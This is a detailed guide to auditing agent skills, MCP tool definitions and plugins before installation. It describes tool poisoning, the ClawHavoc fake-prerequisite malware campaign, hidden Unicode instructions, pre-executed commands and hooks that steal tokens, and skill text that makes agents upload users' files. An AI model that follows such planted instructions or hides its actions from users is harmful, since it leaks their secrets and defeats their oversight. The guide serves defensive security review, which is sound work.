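# Auditing Third-Party AI Agent Skills Before Installation

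## What an agent skill is and what it can do once installed

An agent skill is a folder of instructions, often with scripts and reference files, that an AI agent uses for a particular kind of work, such as filling in PDF forms or preparing a software release. Anyone can write and publish a skill. Once a user installs it, the agent follows the instructions and runs the scripts on the user's behalf. Auditing a skill means working out what it will make the agent do, and whether that matches what the publisher declared, before installing it where it could reach real files and passwords.

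### Agents, tools, skills and servers

An agent is a language model connected to tools that let it read files, run commands and use the network. For example, an agent can sort a folder of invoices, while a chatbot can only explain how to do it. Each tool is a function the model can call. The model's only information about a tool comes from its tool definition, which consists mainly of a name, a description and an input schema. To use a tool, the model writes its name and inputs, then ordinary software around the model makes the call and passes back the result.

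Anthropic introduced skills for its Claude models in October 2025, in *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025). It published the format as an open standard that December, and agents from other makers now load the same skill folders.

A skill supplies know-how, but an agent often relies on an MCP server for a live connection to a database or an outside service. An MCP server is a program that offers the agent tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common message format that Anthropic released in November 2024. The server can run on the user's computer or on someone else's. The MCP documentation describes a file-system server that the Claude Desktop application launches on the user's machine and a server that the error-tracking service Sentry runs on its own platform.

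Skills and servers are often used together, and a plugin bundles them so that they can be installed in one step. *Agent Plugins package your skills, tools, and more* (Hou, Wang and Blount, 2026) describes a skill and a server that together query a reporting database and turn the results into a weekly summary. Until recently, a plugin's author had to maintain a separate manifest for each agent product. On August 6, 2026, GitHub published a shared format with AWS, Anysphere, Microsoft, OpenAI and Vercel, and Google joined as a core maintainer, according to GitHub's *Agent Plugins 1.0 in VS Code, Copilot CLI, and the Copilot app* (2026). Vercel's *Introducing Agent Plugins 1.0.0* lists ChatGPT, Codex, Cursor, GitHub Copilot, Kiro and VS Code as supporting it at launch. The standard covers only the package, and each product still sets its own rules for installing plugins and for what they may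 do.

An agent or its user can install skills from registries, which are public sites such as ClawHub or skills.sh. ClawHub serves OpenClaw, an open-source agent. Unit 42's *Trust No Skill* reports that the OpenClaw registry listed 49,943 skills when researchers at the security vendor Palo Alto Networks crawled it in early 2026. Anyone can publish there, and attackers have, as in the ClawHavoc campaign.

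### The folder and the order in which an agent loads it

Agent Skills' *Specification* requires only one file, SKILL.md. A fuller skill might look like this:

```
quarterly-report/
├── SKILL.md              metadata header, then instructions
├── scripts/
│   └── build_chart.py    code the agent can run
├── references/
│   └── table_names.md    documents the agent can read
└── assets/
    └── template.docx     templates, images, data files
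```

The author may add any other files and folders alongside SKILL.md. That file opens with a header of labelled fields, two of which are required. The name can be up to 64 characters long and must match the folder's name. The description can be up to 1,024 characters long and covers what the skill does and when to use it. Optional fields cover the licence, free-form metadata such as the author's name, and "compatibility", where the author can mention that the skill needs a certain program or internet access. The instructions follow the header in ordinary formatted text and can contain anything.

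A skill's author has to declare very little in this header. No field requires them to list the files the skill reads or the machines it contacts, and according to the specification, most skills don't need the compatibility field. The project supplies a validator, but it checks only that the header is valid and the names follow the rules, so a malicious skill can pass. An auditor therefore has to rely mostly on prose for a skill's declared behaviour, and that prose is often incomplete. Unit 42 found at least one mismatch between declared and actual behaviour in 80% of the skills it crawled, and attributed most of the mismatches to careless documentation.

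The optional `allowed-tools` field lists tools the skill may use without asking the user for approval, such as every command of the version-control program git. The specification describes the field only as pre-approval, though a reader could mistake it for a limit on the skill, like a phone app's permissions list. A longer list means the agent asks the user less often. The field is experimental, and agents differ in whether they support it.

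An agent does not read the whole folder at once. It loads a skill in stages:

1. At startup it loads the name and description of every installed skill, about 100 tokens each (a token is a word or part of a word).
2. When a task matches a description, it reads the full text of SKILL.md, which authors should keep under 5,000 tokens.
3. It opens the other files only if the task calls for them.

Anthropic's developer documentation, *Agent Skills*, describes how Claude loads a PDF skill in stages. When a user asks for a summary of a PDF, Claude matches the request to the skill's description and reads SKILL.md. That file also mentions a separate guide to filling in forms, which Claude doesn't open because the task involves no form.

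A file in a skill can go unused through many tasks and then be used in a later one, so an auditor who runs a single trial sees only part of the skill. When Claude runs a bundled script, only the script's output enters the model's context (the text it has in front of it), not the code. This saves tokens, but it also means that the model normally doesn't check the code. If the output looks like a finished chart, the model has only that output to judge the script by.

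### How a skill differs from an ordinary library

A conventional software library is a collection of functions that a programmer's own program calls. A malicious library can do great harm, but it does so through code, whereas a skill can also do harm through its text. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) attributes this difference to the agent that stands between the package and its effects, so hidden instructions can produce malicious behaviour even when the bundled code is clean.

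The text of a skill matters because it enters the model's context. According to Anthropic's documentation, each skill's description goes into the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, and stays there whether or not the skill is used. The body of SKILL.md is added when the skill is used. In an August 2026 guide to Claude Code plugins, the software company Red Hat writes that the body becomes part of the model's instructions, and concludes that approving a change to the file means approving an addition to those instructions.

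At least one large study has tested how readily agents act on such text. Vaughan's *Malicious Skill Files and the Agent Plugins Supply Chain* summarises the August 2026 study, in which Yang and colleagues took 471 commands from a public library of simulated attacks. They had six language models write harmless-looking skill text that presented each command as a required setup step, producing 2,826 skill files. Across 5,629 runs, the attack succeeded about 96% of the time on Google's Gemini CLI and 72 to 74% of the time on Qwen Code. The agents explicitly recognised a safety problem in under 2% of runs. When an attack failed, it was usually because the agent had not engaged with the file at all.

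The study tested only two agents, and others may refuse more often. It also did not compare skill text with the same command typed by a user, so "roughly the authority of a user's request" is an untested working assumption. It is still a prudent one for an auditor, because the agents almost never noticed a bad instruction in those runs.

What a skill's code can do depends on where it runs. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a skill has the same network access as any other program on the user's computer. According to Red Hat, plugins there don't run in a sandbox (an environment that restricts what a program can touch), and every component inherits the user's full permissions. Those permissions cover the user's documents and any passwords or access keys stored where the user's programs can read them. Through Anthropic's programming interface, by contrast, the same skill runs in a container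 that has no network access and cannot install further packages. OpenAI's Codex does use a sandbox, but according to Vaughan it applies one to the whole session, so trusted and untrusted plugins in the same session have identical permissions. Because of these differences, a skill that behaved well in a sealed container may still cause harm on a laptop, where it has more access.

The Agent Plugins format does not confine running plugins either. Agent Plugins requires clients, the programs that load plugins, to reject any package file whose path leads outside the plugin's folder, but it states that these rules do not sandbox a program once the plugin has launched it. The manifest, plugin.json, has fields for details such as name, version, description and author, but none for permissions.

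Red Hat describes a chain in which a skill invokes a command, the command calls a script, and the script contacts an MCP server, although the user agreed only to the installation. Many agents ask before running a command, but a user who approves a script approves everything in it, including any other program it starts. Even the installation may get less scrutiny than the user assumes. A Model Context Protocol proposal on one-click installation of local servers would require clients to show the exact command and get explicit consent, because some clients could run such commands without showing them to the user.

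Vendors also treat users as having consented to more than many users would expect. Red Hat describes Hookify, a plugin in Anthropic's official marketplace that read rule files from the user's open project and passed their contents to the model through a trusted channel. The firm Pluto Security planted five sets of instructions disguised as ordinary project conventions, and each led Claude Opus 4.6 to leak secrets from the machine. Anthropic closed the report as working as designed because, in its view, a user who marks a folder as trusted has trusted the instructions in it. By that reasoning, users have to check the instructions before they trust the folder. Anthropic advises using only skills that users wrote themselves or got from Anthropic, and otherwise reviewing every bundled file, including images.

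### What an outsider can inspect

How much a reviewer can check depends on the kind of component. A local skill is the easiest to review because all its files can be opened. Agent Plugins uses plain folders instead of archive formats partly so that people can inspect a plugin with everyday tools. Even with a local skill, a reviewer may be unable to check files that are hard to read, such as compiled programs, or anything the skill downloads while running.

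Plugins need an extra check because they may include folders for a specific client, while the shared format covers only skills and MCP servers. These folders can contain hooks, which are commands that run automatically at set moments. In Claude Code, a hook can run at the start of every session, before the user types anything. Clients ignore folders meant for other clients, so a plugin that is harmless in one product may run hooks in another. The auditor therefore has to review the plugin for the product in which it will be used.

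Local MCP servers run on the user's machine, and Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* warns that they may have direct access to the user's system. A plugin's mcp.json file gives the command that starts the server. The command may run a program inside the plugin, which the auditor can examine like any script, or a program installed elsewhere on the computer. One example in the Agent Plugins specification uses npx, which can download a package and run it in one step, so the server's code may not be in the plugin's folder. The tool definitions may also be missing from the folder, because the server supplies them when the agent requests them, and the auditor may have to start the server in isolation to see them.

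With a remote MCP server, the package contains little more than a web address. An outsider can connect, list the tools and study the replies, but cannot read the server's code or see what the operator does with the data it receives. One advantage is that a remote server cannot open files on the user's disk by itself, though it receives what the agent sends and its replies can influence what the agent does next. Remote servers are hard to audit because the operator can change them at any time without changing the installed package. The US National Security Agency notes in *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) that an already approved server can often gain new capabilities or access to more data without a fresh request for approval. The agency recommends running servers locally where possible and giving their code the strictest review an organisation has.

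### The audit in outline

The auditor first copies the package into an isolated environment that holds no real credentials, and works only on that copy. From the header, documentation and tool definitions, the auditor lists what the publisher declares: the skill's purpose, the files and programs it needs, and the machines it should contact. The auditor then reads the instructions and code to see what they would cause to happen, and runs the skill in isolation to record what does happen, especially every outbound call (a connection that the skill or the agent opens to another machine). Next, the auditor compares these findings with the declarations. In Unit 42's version of the test, a skill passes if everything it does falls within what it declares. The auditor looks for an explanation of any mismatch before judging it, since an undeclared connection may be a forgotten update check or the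 theft of a password. Truong-Le and colleagues caution that the absence of malicious behaviour in a run is not enough to conclude that a skill is benign. The auditor decides on all of this together and, if the answer is yes, pins the installation to the exact version examined, usually by a cryptographic hash (a short fingerprint that changes if any file does), so that a later update cannot replace it unnoticed.

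## Reading the tool definitions and instructions

An audit begins with the skill's SKILL.md file, any documents that file refers to, and the definitions of any tools that come with the skill. Reading them takes no special software, but it matters where the auditor keeps the copy and which program opens it.

### Where to keep the copy and how to open it

An agent can load a skill because of where the skill's folder is. According to Anthropic's *Extend Claude with skills*, part of the Claude Code manual, Claude Code looks for a `.claude/skills` folder in the directory where the user starts it and in every parent directory up to the top of the project. It also watches those folders, so a skill copied into one becomes available in the current session. It loads skills from folders below the starting directory the first time Claude reads or edits a file in the same part of the project. If an auditor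 downloads a project into the working directory and asks Claude to review it, Claude may therefore load the skills under review.

A project skill called `code-review` also replaces Claude Code's bundled command of the same name, so an auditor who types that command inside the project runs the third-party skill instead. Other agents search other folders. *Scary Agent Skills*, a post on the security blog Embrace The Red, lists separate folders for OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. The safest place for the copy is a directory that no agent searches and that belongs to no project.

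The same care applies to a code editor with a built-in agent. Microsoft's *Secure development with AI in VS Code* advises users to open unfamiliar projects in Restricted Mode and to check each project's tasks, hooks and MCP server commands before marking it as trusted. Once a project is trusted, its MCP servers can start without a further prompt.

The auditor should open the files in a plain text editor, because a formatted preview hides comments and link addresses that the model receives. The raw file also shows any specially marked commands in a SKILL.md written for Claude Code. The program runs these commands as soon as someone invokes the skill, before Claude receives the text, so Claude cannot refuse to run them. Claude receives only their output in place of the commands. These commands are worth searching for first. Anthropic's `disableSkillShellExecution` setting turns them off in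 skills from users, projects and plugins.

### The fields of a tool definition

If the skill comes with an MCP server, the auditor should request its tool definitions and save the raw reply, because a client may display only part of it. A long list arrives in several pages, and the auditor needs all of them. A server may also offer different tools to accounts with different permissions, so the auditor should make the request from a test account with the same permissions as the real user.

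Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) sets out the fields in a tool definition. It is part of the protocol's 28 July 2026 version, which is still current. The next version is planned for 30 March 2027.

| Field | What it does | What it only claims | Who must check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| `name` | Lets the model call the tool | What the tool is for | Nobody; the naming rules are recommendations |
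| `title`, `icons` | Change what the user sees | What the tool is or who made it | Nobody |
| `description` | Puts text in front of the model | What the tool does | Nobody |
| `inputSchema` | Sets out the data the model should send | That the tool needs those data | The server |
| `outputSchema` | Sets out the shape of the results | What comes back | The server; clients are only advised to |
| `annotations` | Can lead a client to skip a confirmation | That the tool only reads, for example | The client must distrust them unless it trusts the server |

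None of these fields limits what the server's code can do. A local server whose only tool "looks up the weather" can still read the disk. Most of the protections for the user are also recommendations, so a client can comply with the specification without following them. These include letting a person refuse any call, asking before sensitive operations, and showing the inputs before sending them.

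The input schema is the most useful field to an auditor because it shows what data the server requests. The specification's sample weather tool takes one input, a city name or postcode. If a weather tool also had a free-text field called "context" or "notes", the auditor should ask why, because a model could put the contents of a file there. The server is responsible for validating inputs, even though it is the program being audited.

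A tool's name is worth checking against those of the tools the user already has. Names only have to be unique within one server, so two servers can each offer a tool called `search`. The specification recommends but does not require that clients tell them apart, for instance by adding a prefix.

A false claim could help an attacker most in a tool's annotations. Four of them describe risk: whether the tool only reads, whether its changes can destroy something, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether it deals with outside systems. A tool with no annotations counts as the riskier kind on all four. In a blog post about these annotations, Model Context Protocol (2026) warns that a server can mark a tool as read-only and delete files anyway.

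Clients are supposed to distrust annotations from untrusted servers, but according to the same post, most clients treat a server as trusted once the user has installed it. A false read-only annotation could then remove the confirmation step that would have exposed it. The post recommends network controls or sandboxing wherever a user needs a guarantee. For the auditor, an annotation is a claim to check against the code and the test run.

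### The fields of a SKILL.md header

The header of a skill is looser still. When the format became an open standard, Willison (2025), the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection" for instructions planted in text that a model reads, called it "quite heavily under-specified". The examples he gave were the metadata and allowed-tools fields. In practice, what a field does depends on the agent. Claude Code treats the six standard fields as follows:

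| Field | What it permits | What it only claims | What Claude Code does with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| `name` | Nothing | What the skill is | Shows it in lists; for plugins, also uses it in the command |
| `description` | Nothing, though it influences when the model loads the skill | What the skill does | Puts it in the model's context |
| `license` | Nothing | The legal terms | Accepts it and does nothing |
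| `compatibility` | Nothing | Which programs or network access the skill needs | Accepts it and does nothing |
| `metadata` | Nothing | Anything, such as an author or version | Accepts it and does nothing |
| `allowed-tools` | Use of the listed tools without approval | That the task needs them | Applies it until the user's next message |

The metadata is no evidence of who made a skill, since anyone can write a famous company's name there.

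Only `allowed-tools` grants permissions. The entry `Bash` by itself covers every shell command, while a narrower entry can cover a single bundled script. Even a narrow entry lets that script run without a permission prompt, so the auditor should read that script before any other. Anthropic warns that a skill can use `allowed-tools` to give itself broad access. If the skill arrives inside a project, the grant takes effect once the user accepts the folder's trust dialog. The grant ends when the user sends their next message, but the skill's instructions stay in the conversation for the rest of the session.

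How reliably the field works is less clear. Embrace The Red found in early 2026 that Claude generally kept asking for permission even when a skill had set the field. An auditor should still assume that the field grants permission as documented. To stop a skill from using a tool, a user has to add a deny rule to their own settings.

Claude Code also accepts fields outside the standard. The `disallowed-tools` field restricts the agent by removing tools until the user's next message. The `hooks` field lets a skill define its own hooks, and the auditor should review their commands as code. The `user-invocable` field can hide a skill from the user's menu while still letting the model load it. Anthropic's upload page and API reject skills with any extra field, so finding one suggests that the author wrote the skill for Claude Code.

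### Tool poisoning

Once the auditor understands the fields, they can check the text inside for instructions that don't belong there. The best-known case is tool poisoning, in which someone puts malicious instructions in a tool's description. Invariant Labs named the attack in its *MCP Security Notification* (April 2025).

The researchers built a tool that added two numbers. Its schema had a third input, a free-text note, that addition doesn't need. In the tool's description, they told the model to read the agent's configuration file and the user's private login key, and to send both in the note. They also told it to chat about arithmetic while doing this and not to mention the files. Cursor, a coding agent, followed the instructions. It asked the user to confirm the call, but the dialog didn't show the full input, so the user couldn't see the key.

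In another experiment, the researchers connected Cursor to a trusted email tool and their own adding tool. This time they claimed in the adding tool's description that, for technical reasons, every email had to go to a different address. Cursor then sent all emails to that address, even when the user had named another recipient. This worked without anyone using the adding tool, because its description only had to be in the model's context.

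Anyone who read either description in full would have seen the problem. An honest adding tool doesn't need:

- an input unrelated to the sum
- rules for somebody else's email tool
- a request to keep the user in the dark
- a warning that everything will break if the model disobeys.

A tool description may reasonably include instructions for the model to call another tool from the same server first, or not to show raw data to the user. Instructions about a different server's tools are much harder to justify, as are instructions to conceal an action.

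Clients have changed since then. VS Code always asks for confirmation before it runs a tool from an MCP server, according to GitHub's *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections*. GitHub's *MCP registry and allowlist controls for VS Code Stable in public preview* (2025) describes a control that lets organisations restrict which servers their developers use. It checks the name and address of remote servers, but at the time it checked only the name of local ones, so a developer could get around it by editing the configuration.

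These changes help most when the client displays a call's inputs and the user reads them. A user who saw the wrong address in an email call could stop it. But a confirmation covers only one call, and the poisoned description stays in context for later calls. Invariant Labs had asked clients to make the descriptions themselves visible to users. The current specification only recommends that applications make clear which tools the model can use, so an auditor can't count on a client to show the full text.

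The attack is still in use. Microsoft (2026) reported in June that attackers had used such techniques during the year against a growing range of company agents, though it named no victims. In its example, a finance team connects its agent to an outside server that checks suppliers' bank details. A later update to the tool's description makes the agent collect thirty unpaid invoices and attach a summary of them to an ordinary request. The agent has permission for every step, and the analyst sees a normal answer.

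The post's main advice is to review tool descriptions as strictly as an agent's standing instructions and to look for commands in text that should be documentation. This advice is free to follow, though Microsoft sells several of the products that the post recommends.

### Fake prerequisites and the ClawHavoc campaign

The instructions in a SKILL.md can also target the person installing the skill. The largest known case is ClawHavoc, which the security firm Koi uncovered in early 2026. Koi (2026) audited all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub with the help of an OpenClaw agent, and the researcher Oren Yomtov validated every finding. Koi classed 341 skills as malicious and attributed 335 of them to one campaign. By 16 February, it had found 824 malicious skills among more than 10,700, and the malicious share had fallen from about 12% to under 8%.

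The skills were disguised as popular tools such as cryptocurrency wallet trackers, YouTube summarisers and automatic updaters. Their documentation looked professional, but its "Prerequisites" section included instructions to install a helper program first. Windows users had to download an archive and open it with a supplied password. Mac users had to copy a script from a web page and paste it into their terminal. Both methods installed malware that steals passwords and other secrets.

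Antivirus software was little help because the packages themselves contained almost no code. *From Automation to Infection* (2026), by the malware-scanning service VirusTotal, describes a skill called "Yahoo Finance", one of 314 malicious skills from a single publisher. No antivirus engine flagged the package, though several flagged the program it told Windows users to download. VirusTotal was promoting its own AI-based analysis, which did catch the skill, but it also acknowledged that the real behaviour would be obvious to anyone who read SKILL.md.

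Several details could have made a careful reader suspicious. A free public program doesn't need a password that everyone can read, but a password keeps scanners from looking inside the archive. The helper program had the agent's name but came from an unrelated personal account. A tool that summarises videos also has little reason to make its user paste in a script from a text-sharing site.

A legitimate prerequisite is usually a well-known program, such as git or Python, that the user can get from its own makers. The auditor can therefore check a prerequisite by searching for the program independently instead of following the skill's link. If the program is available only at that link, the auditor should not proceed.

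Of the 341 malicious skills Koi found, 338 would have failed this test: the 335 in the main campaign and three that asked users to install a fake login tool. Detecting the other three required looking at the code. Two had a back door deep in working functions, and one, a supposed weather tool, sent the agent's settings file to an outside address. These numbers probably make careful reading look more effective than it is, because crude skills are easier to find and Koi may have missed well-hidden ones.

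Other audits of ClawHub produced different figures. *ClawdPwned* reported that 49 of 2,556 skills (about 2%) were likely malicious, and that about 70% of those contained instructions or code to fetch and run something. Bitdefender, cited by Unit 42, estimated that about 17% of the skills it analyzed in the platform's first weeks carried malicious payloads. The audits covered different samples and may have defined "malicious" differently, so none of these figures is a reliable base rate.

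A registry listing revealed little about the publisher. The Hacker News reported that anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could upload a skill. OpenClaw's creator has since added a way for users to report skills, and the site by default hides any skill with more than three separate reports, which protects later users more than the first ones.

A skill that treats an outside page as an authority is a warning sign, and fake prerequisites are one example. The Next Web's *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* describes a skill that contained no malicious setup steps but sent the agent to documentation at a link the skill's makers controlled. The auditor should list every web address in the package and note whether the skill takes data from it, such as an exchange rate, or instructions. If the agent must follow the steps on a page, that page is effectively part of the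 skill, and the page's owner can change it after the audit.

### Text that a screen does not show

ClawHavoc's instructions were visible, but some text is invisible even in a plain text editor. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, includes "tag" characters that mirror the ordinary alphabet but that most programs don't display. A model still receives them, and Embrace The Red lists Gemini, Claude and Grok as known to interpret them as instructions.

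To test this, the blog's author took a skill about security practices from OpenAI's curated collection and added invisible instructions to a copy. The file looked normal on screen, but Claude Code followed the hidden text and ran a command. It did so without asking because the author had turned on automatic approval for such commands. When the author tried again on 10 February 2026, Claude Code consistently detected the hidden characters and refused. The author couldn't tell whether Anthropic had fixed the problem on purpose, and found no such protection for skills on the claude.ai website.

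Invisible tag characters are easy to check for: a scanner can search a whole folder for them, and a decoder can turn them back into readable letters. Embrace The Red published such a scanner and ran it over ClawHub and OpenAI's skills. It found invisible characters in both, but no hidden instructions. Most came from emoji, and a few were test cases for security scanners. A stray invisible character is therefore weak evidence of malice, but a long unbroken run that decodes into sentences is stronger evidence, because an honest author has no reason to hide instructions from the reader.

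The auditor should scan every text file in the package, along with the saved tool definitions, for hidden text. Embrace The Red found that some skill scanners don't check for it, so a clean result from a general scanner doesn't rule it out. An auditor without a special tool can make a second copy of the text, delete everything except ordinary letters, digits and punctuation from it, and compare the two copies. The differences will include any hidden text, along with accented letters and emoji.

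### An invented example: a skill for invoices

The following skill is invented, and its web address uses a domain reserved for examples. The skill turns PDF invoices into spreadsheet rows and converts foreign currencies into euros. Its folder contains SKILL.md, one script and a short document about the columns.

```
---
name: invoice-rows
description: Turns PDF invoices into spreadsheet rows, with totals
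  in euros. Use when the user wants invoices entered in a table.
compatibility: Requires Python 3.12 and internet access
allowed-tools: Read Bash(python3:*)
---

# Invoice rows

1. Ask the user which folder holds the invoices.
2. Run: python3 scripts/extract_rows.py FOLDER
   The script reads each PDF in the folder and adds one row
   per invoice to invoices.csv in the same folder.
3. For other currencies, the script gets the rate for the
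   invoice date from https://rates.example.com
   The service needs no account or key.
4. Show the user the new rows. references/columns.md explains
   the columns.
```

The auditor goes through the text line by line and writes down everything the skill says it will touch:

| | Declared | Unclear from the text |
|---|---|---|
| Files read | PDFs in the folder the user names; `references/columns.md` | Whether the script also searches subfolders |
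| Files written | `invoices.csv` in the same folder | Whether it leaves temporary files elsewhere |
| Commands | `python3` with `scripts/extract_rows.py` | Whether the script starts other programs |
| Credentials | None | Nothing |
| Network destinations | `rates.example.com`, for exchange rates | Exactly what the script sends there |

Some of these entries require judgement. The compatibility line mentions internet access in general, but the instructions name only one service and one purpose. The auditor should use the narrower reading, because "internet access" would cover a connection to any machine on the internet. For the same reason, the auditor should record "none" for any type of access the skill doesn't mention. This skill mentions no passwords or keys, so if its script looks for one, the publisher needs to explain why.

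The `allowed-tools` line grants permission, so it is not on this list. It also grants more than the task requires. The skill needs to run one script, but the line pre-approves every `python3` command, including any that the model writes itself. This shortcut is common and does not prove bad intent. The auditor can ask the publisher to narrow the line, or remove it from the installed copy to keep the approval prompt.

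The text has none of the warning signs described above. It contains no instructions to download anything extra or hide anything, and none about other tools. The only outside address in it is a data source.

The auditor can also work out what data the exchange-rate service should receive. To look up a rate, it needs two currency codes and a date, but not the supplier's name, the bank details or the invoice itself. The auditor adds this to the list next to the address, because a script could contact only the declared service and still send it data it doesn't need. Once the list exists, software can do part of the comparison between it and the script.

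## Reading the bundled code and its dependencies

The auditor now has a list of what the invoice skill should touch and needs a second list of what its code would touch. Making this list involves only reading, but the order matters because an auditor who starts with the main script can spend an hour on it and miss a small file beside it that runs automatically.

### List every file

The first step is to list every file in the folder, with its path, size and type. The list must include hidden files (on Mac and Linux, those whose names start with a dot), which most file browsers leave out. It should come from the operating system, because an agent's summary can be wrong or manipulated. The software consultancy SSW warns that a malicious skill can contain instructions for a reviewing model to report no problems. SSW recommends using a scanner that works from fixed patterns or, failing that,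 opening every file by hand.

The invoice skill should have exactly three files: SKILL.md, `scripts/extract_rows.py` and `references/columns.md`. If the listing shows a fourth, the auditor needs to find out what would use it, even if SKILL.md never mentions it, because installers tend to copy everything. According to VentureBeat, the `npx skills add` command copies the whole folder into the user's project except for version-control data, one metadata file and files whose names begin with an underscore.

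*Beyond source code*, by Google researchers Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra (2026), sorts the files that affect coding agents by whether they execute, instruct, connect or extend. The "connect" group is easy to overlook because it contains settings rather than program code. The paper describes two settings files that changed where Claude Code sends its requests. Anyone who used them would have sent their prompts and source code through an unknown company's server, while the agent appeared to work normally. A skill has little reason to include a settings file for the agent itself.

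The auditor can't read compiled programs or archives as text. The publisher should be able to supply the source code and explain why the skill needs the compiled version. Python also leaves compiled copies of scripts in folders named `__pycache__`. These copies may not match the readable scripts, and the auditor can delete them because Python recreates them when needed.

### Find what runs by itself

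Next, the auditor looks for anything that can start without the agent deciding to run it, because the model has no chance to refuse such code if it is dangerous.

| What runs | Where to look | What starts it |
|---|---|---|
| Marked commands | The text of SKILL.md | Invoking the skill in Claude Code |
| Skill hooks | The `hooks` field in the header | Set events, once the skill is in use |
| Plugin hooks | `hooks/hooks.json` | Set events, while the plugin is enabled |
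| Test files | Names containing `.test.` or `.spec.`, and `conftest.py` | The developer's test runner |
| Editor tasks | `tasks.json` | Opening the folder in some code editors |
| Package install scripts | `package.json`, `setup.py` and the packages themselves | Installing dependencies |

Datadog Security Labs' *Malicious Coding Agent Skills and the Risk of Dynamic Context* (2026) shows how much the marked commands matter. Datadog, which sells monitoring for coding agents, found a public skill called Clawsights that offered Claude Code users a leaderboard. Its instructions told the agent to fetch the user's GitHub login token and upload it with a usage report. The researchers changed the upload address to one of their own and ran the skill with Claude Opus 4.6, which recognised the theft and refused.

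They then moved the same two actions into marked commands, which Claude Code runs before the model receives the text. Claude again said it would not execute the skill, but the commands had already sent the token. In ordinary sessions on the user's machine, Anthropic disables marked commands for skills that Claude Code syncs from a claude.ai account, but a copy of the same skill in a local folder can still run them.

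According to Anthropic's *Hooks reference*, Claude Code registers a skill's hooks when the user or Claude invokes the skill and keeps running them for the rest of the session, including during unrelated tasks. A hook can also specify a web address instead of a command, in which case Claude Code sends that address the details of each matching event, such as the command Claude is about to run. A skill can therefore make outbound calls without containing any scripts, so the auditor should add any such address to the list of network destinations.

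Test files bundled with a skill can run even if the agent never opens them. VentureBeat reported in May 2026 on a demonstration of this by Jeevan Jutla of Gecko Security. Two popular JavaScript test runners, Jest and Vitest, search a project for test files, including in hidden folders, so they also find any that came with an installed skill. When a developer runs the project's tests as usual, the skill's test file runs too, with the developer's permissions. Malicious code in the file can run during setup, before the first test, and leave the results looking normal. Teams often commit skills to a shared project, so the file can also run on colleagues' machines and on build servers that hold deployment passwords.

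A careful author may well test their own scripts, so VentureBeat goes too far in claiming that test files have no legitimate reason to be in a skill's folder. But the agent rarely needs those tests, so the auditor can usually remove them from the installed copy. Developers can also configure their test runner to ignore skill folders, which takes about one line.

Editor tasks work in a similar way. Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra describe a `tasks.json` file, disguised as part of a coding challenge, that made the editor download and run code after the user opened the folder. Security engines did not detect the file for several days, although it was plain text.

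### Trace data from source to sink

After checking the code that runs automatically, the auditor can trace where data goes in the scripts that the agent runs on purpose. Programmers call this taint analysis, which follows data from sources to sinks. A source is where a script picks up data worth protecting, such as a document, a password file or an environment variable (a named setting that programs can read, which often holds an access key). A sink is where data leaves or takes effect, such as an outbound call or a command.

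Suppose that `extract_rows.py` contains these three steps among its ordinary work:

| Step | Why it looks harmless alone |
|---|---|
| Read each PDF in the folder | The skill exists to read invoices |
| Convert the file to base64, which represents any data as plain text characters | Programs often do this to put a file in a message |
| Send a request to `rates.example.com` | SKILL.md names this service |

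The skill reads every invoice and sends it to the exchange-rate service. A reviewer who only compares the code's capabilities with the declared list might let this pass, because the skill declared that it reads invoices and that it connects to the service's address.

A benign version of the script also has a path from the invoice to the network, but it extracts the currency and date from the PDF and sends only those. The extraction step should reduce the whole document to a few characters, so the auditor has to check which value reaches the sink and compare it with the earlier note that the service needs two currency codes and a date.

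Working backwards is usually quickest, since a short script has few sinks. For each outbound call, the auditor finds the variable that holds the data, then the line that set it, and continues back to a source. Data can leave in the web address of a request as well as in its body, so the auditor needs to trace both. The auditor should then work forwards from any sensitive source. If the invoice script opened the folder that holds the user's login keys, that would need an explanation even if the data seemed to go no further.

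A text search helps the auditor find starting points for reading the code. SSW suggests searching for download commands, encoded text, functions that execute code, and the usual locations of keys and passwords. Datadog Security Labs publishes similar searches but warns that they can miss wrapper scripts, encoded text and less familiar tools, so a search without matches is weak evidence of safety. If the auditor can't trace a flow through the code, perhaps because its author obfuscated it, the auditor lists the flow as unresolved.

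### Follow flows between the instructions and the code

Tracing what a script does can also require reading SKILL.md. *From Instructions to Exploits* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a skill for editing presentations whose instructions require running a backup script on the finished file after saving it. The script uploads any file it receives to a fixed outside server.

Read separately, the instructions look like a sensible precaution and the script looks like a small upload tool with no particular target. Read together, they reveal the theft: the agent will upload the user's presentation every time. The server's address contains the name of SkillJect, a published research method for generating such attacks, so the skill may have begun as a researcher's test, though the pattern would work just as well for a criminal.

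Zhao and colleagues built a scanner that makes this connection automatically:

1. A language model translates each instruction into simple operations from a fixed list, such as reading a file, running a script, sending a request or installing a package. "Read this file and upload it" becomes two operations, and the second uses the result of the first.
2. Ordinary code analysis turns the bundled scripts into the same kind of graph, and the scanner joins the two graphs into one.
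3. Each piece of data gets labels for how trustworthy its origin is, how sensitive it is and which operations produced it. When two pieces combine, the result takes the lower trust and the higher sensitivity.
4. Fixed rules look for dangerous combinations, such as sensitive data in an outgoing request or text from a hidden encoding in a command.

The language model mostly translates, and the verdict usually comes from the rules. However, when text seems to tell the agent to ignore its safety rules, a model judges whether it is a real instruction or something else, such as a quotation. To check the translation, the researchers compared it with human annotations of 400 instruction steps from ClawHub. Depending on the model, 92.5% to 94.5% of the steps met every requirement. That is good for single steps, but the translation of a twenty-step skill could easily contain an error.

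The researchers then scanned 66,157 skills collected from ClawHub on 20 April 2026. The scanner flagged 2,473 candidates, and the researchers confirmed 627 of them as malicious after test runs and manual review. Two publishers were responsible for 88% of the confirmed skills. About three quarters of the candidates remained unconfirmed, so a suspicious path is a reason to investigate but is far from proof. The scanner can also miss sensitive data in a file whose name doesn't indicate its contents.

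Later instructions can also use a script's output. Suppose the invoice script makes no outbound calls but prints each supplier's bank details as "diagnostic output", and a later line in SKILL.md is an instruction to include any diagnostic output in a feedback form on the publisher's website. The script only prints text and the instruction looks like a normal support request, but together they would cause the agent to send out the bank details. In a manual audit, the simplest way to catch this is to list the steps of SKILL.md in order and note what the script receives and outputs at each one.

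### Check the dependencies

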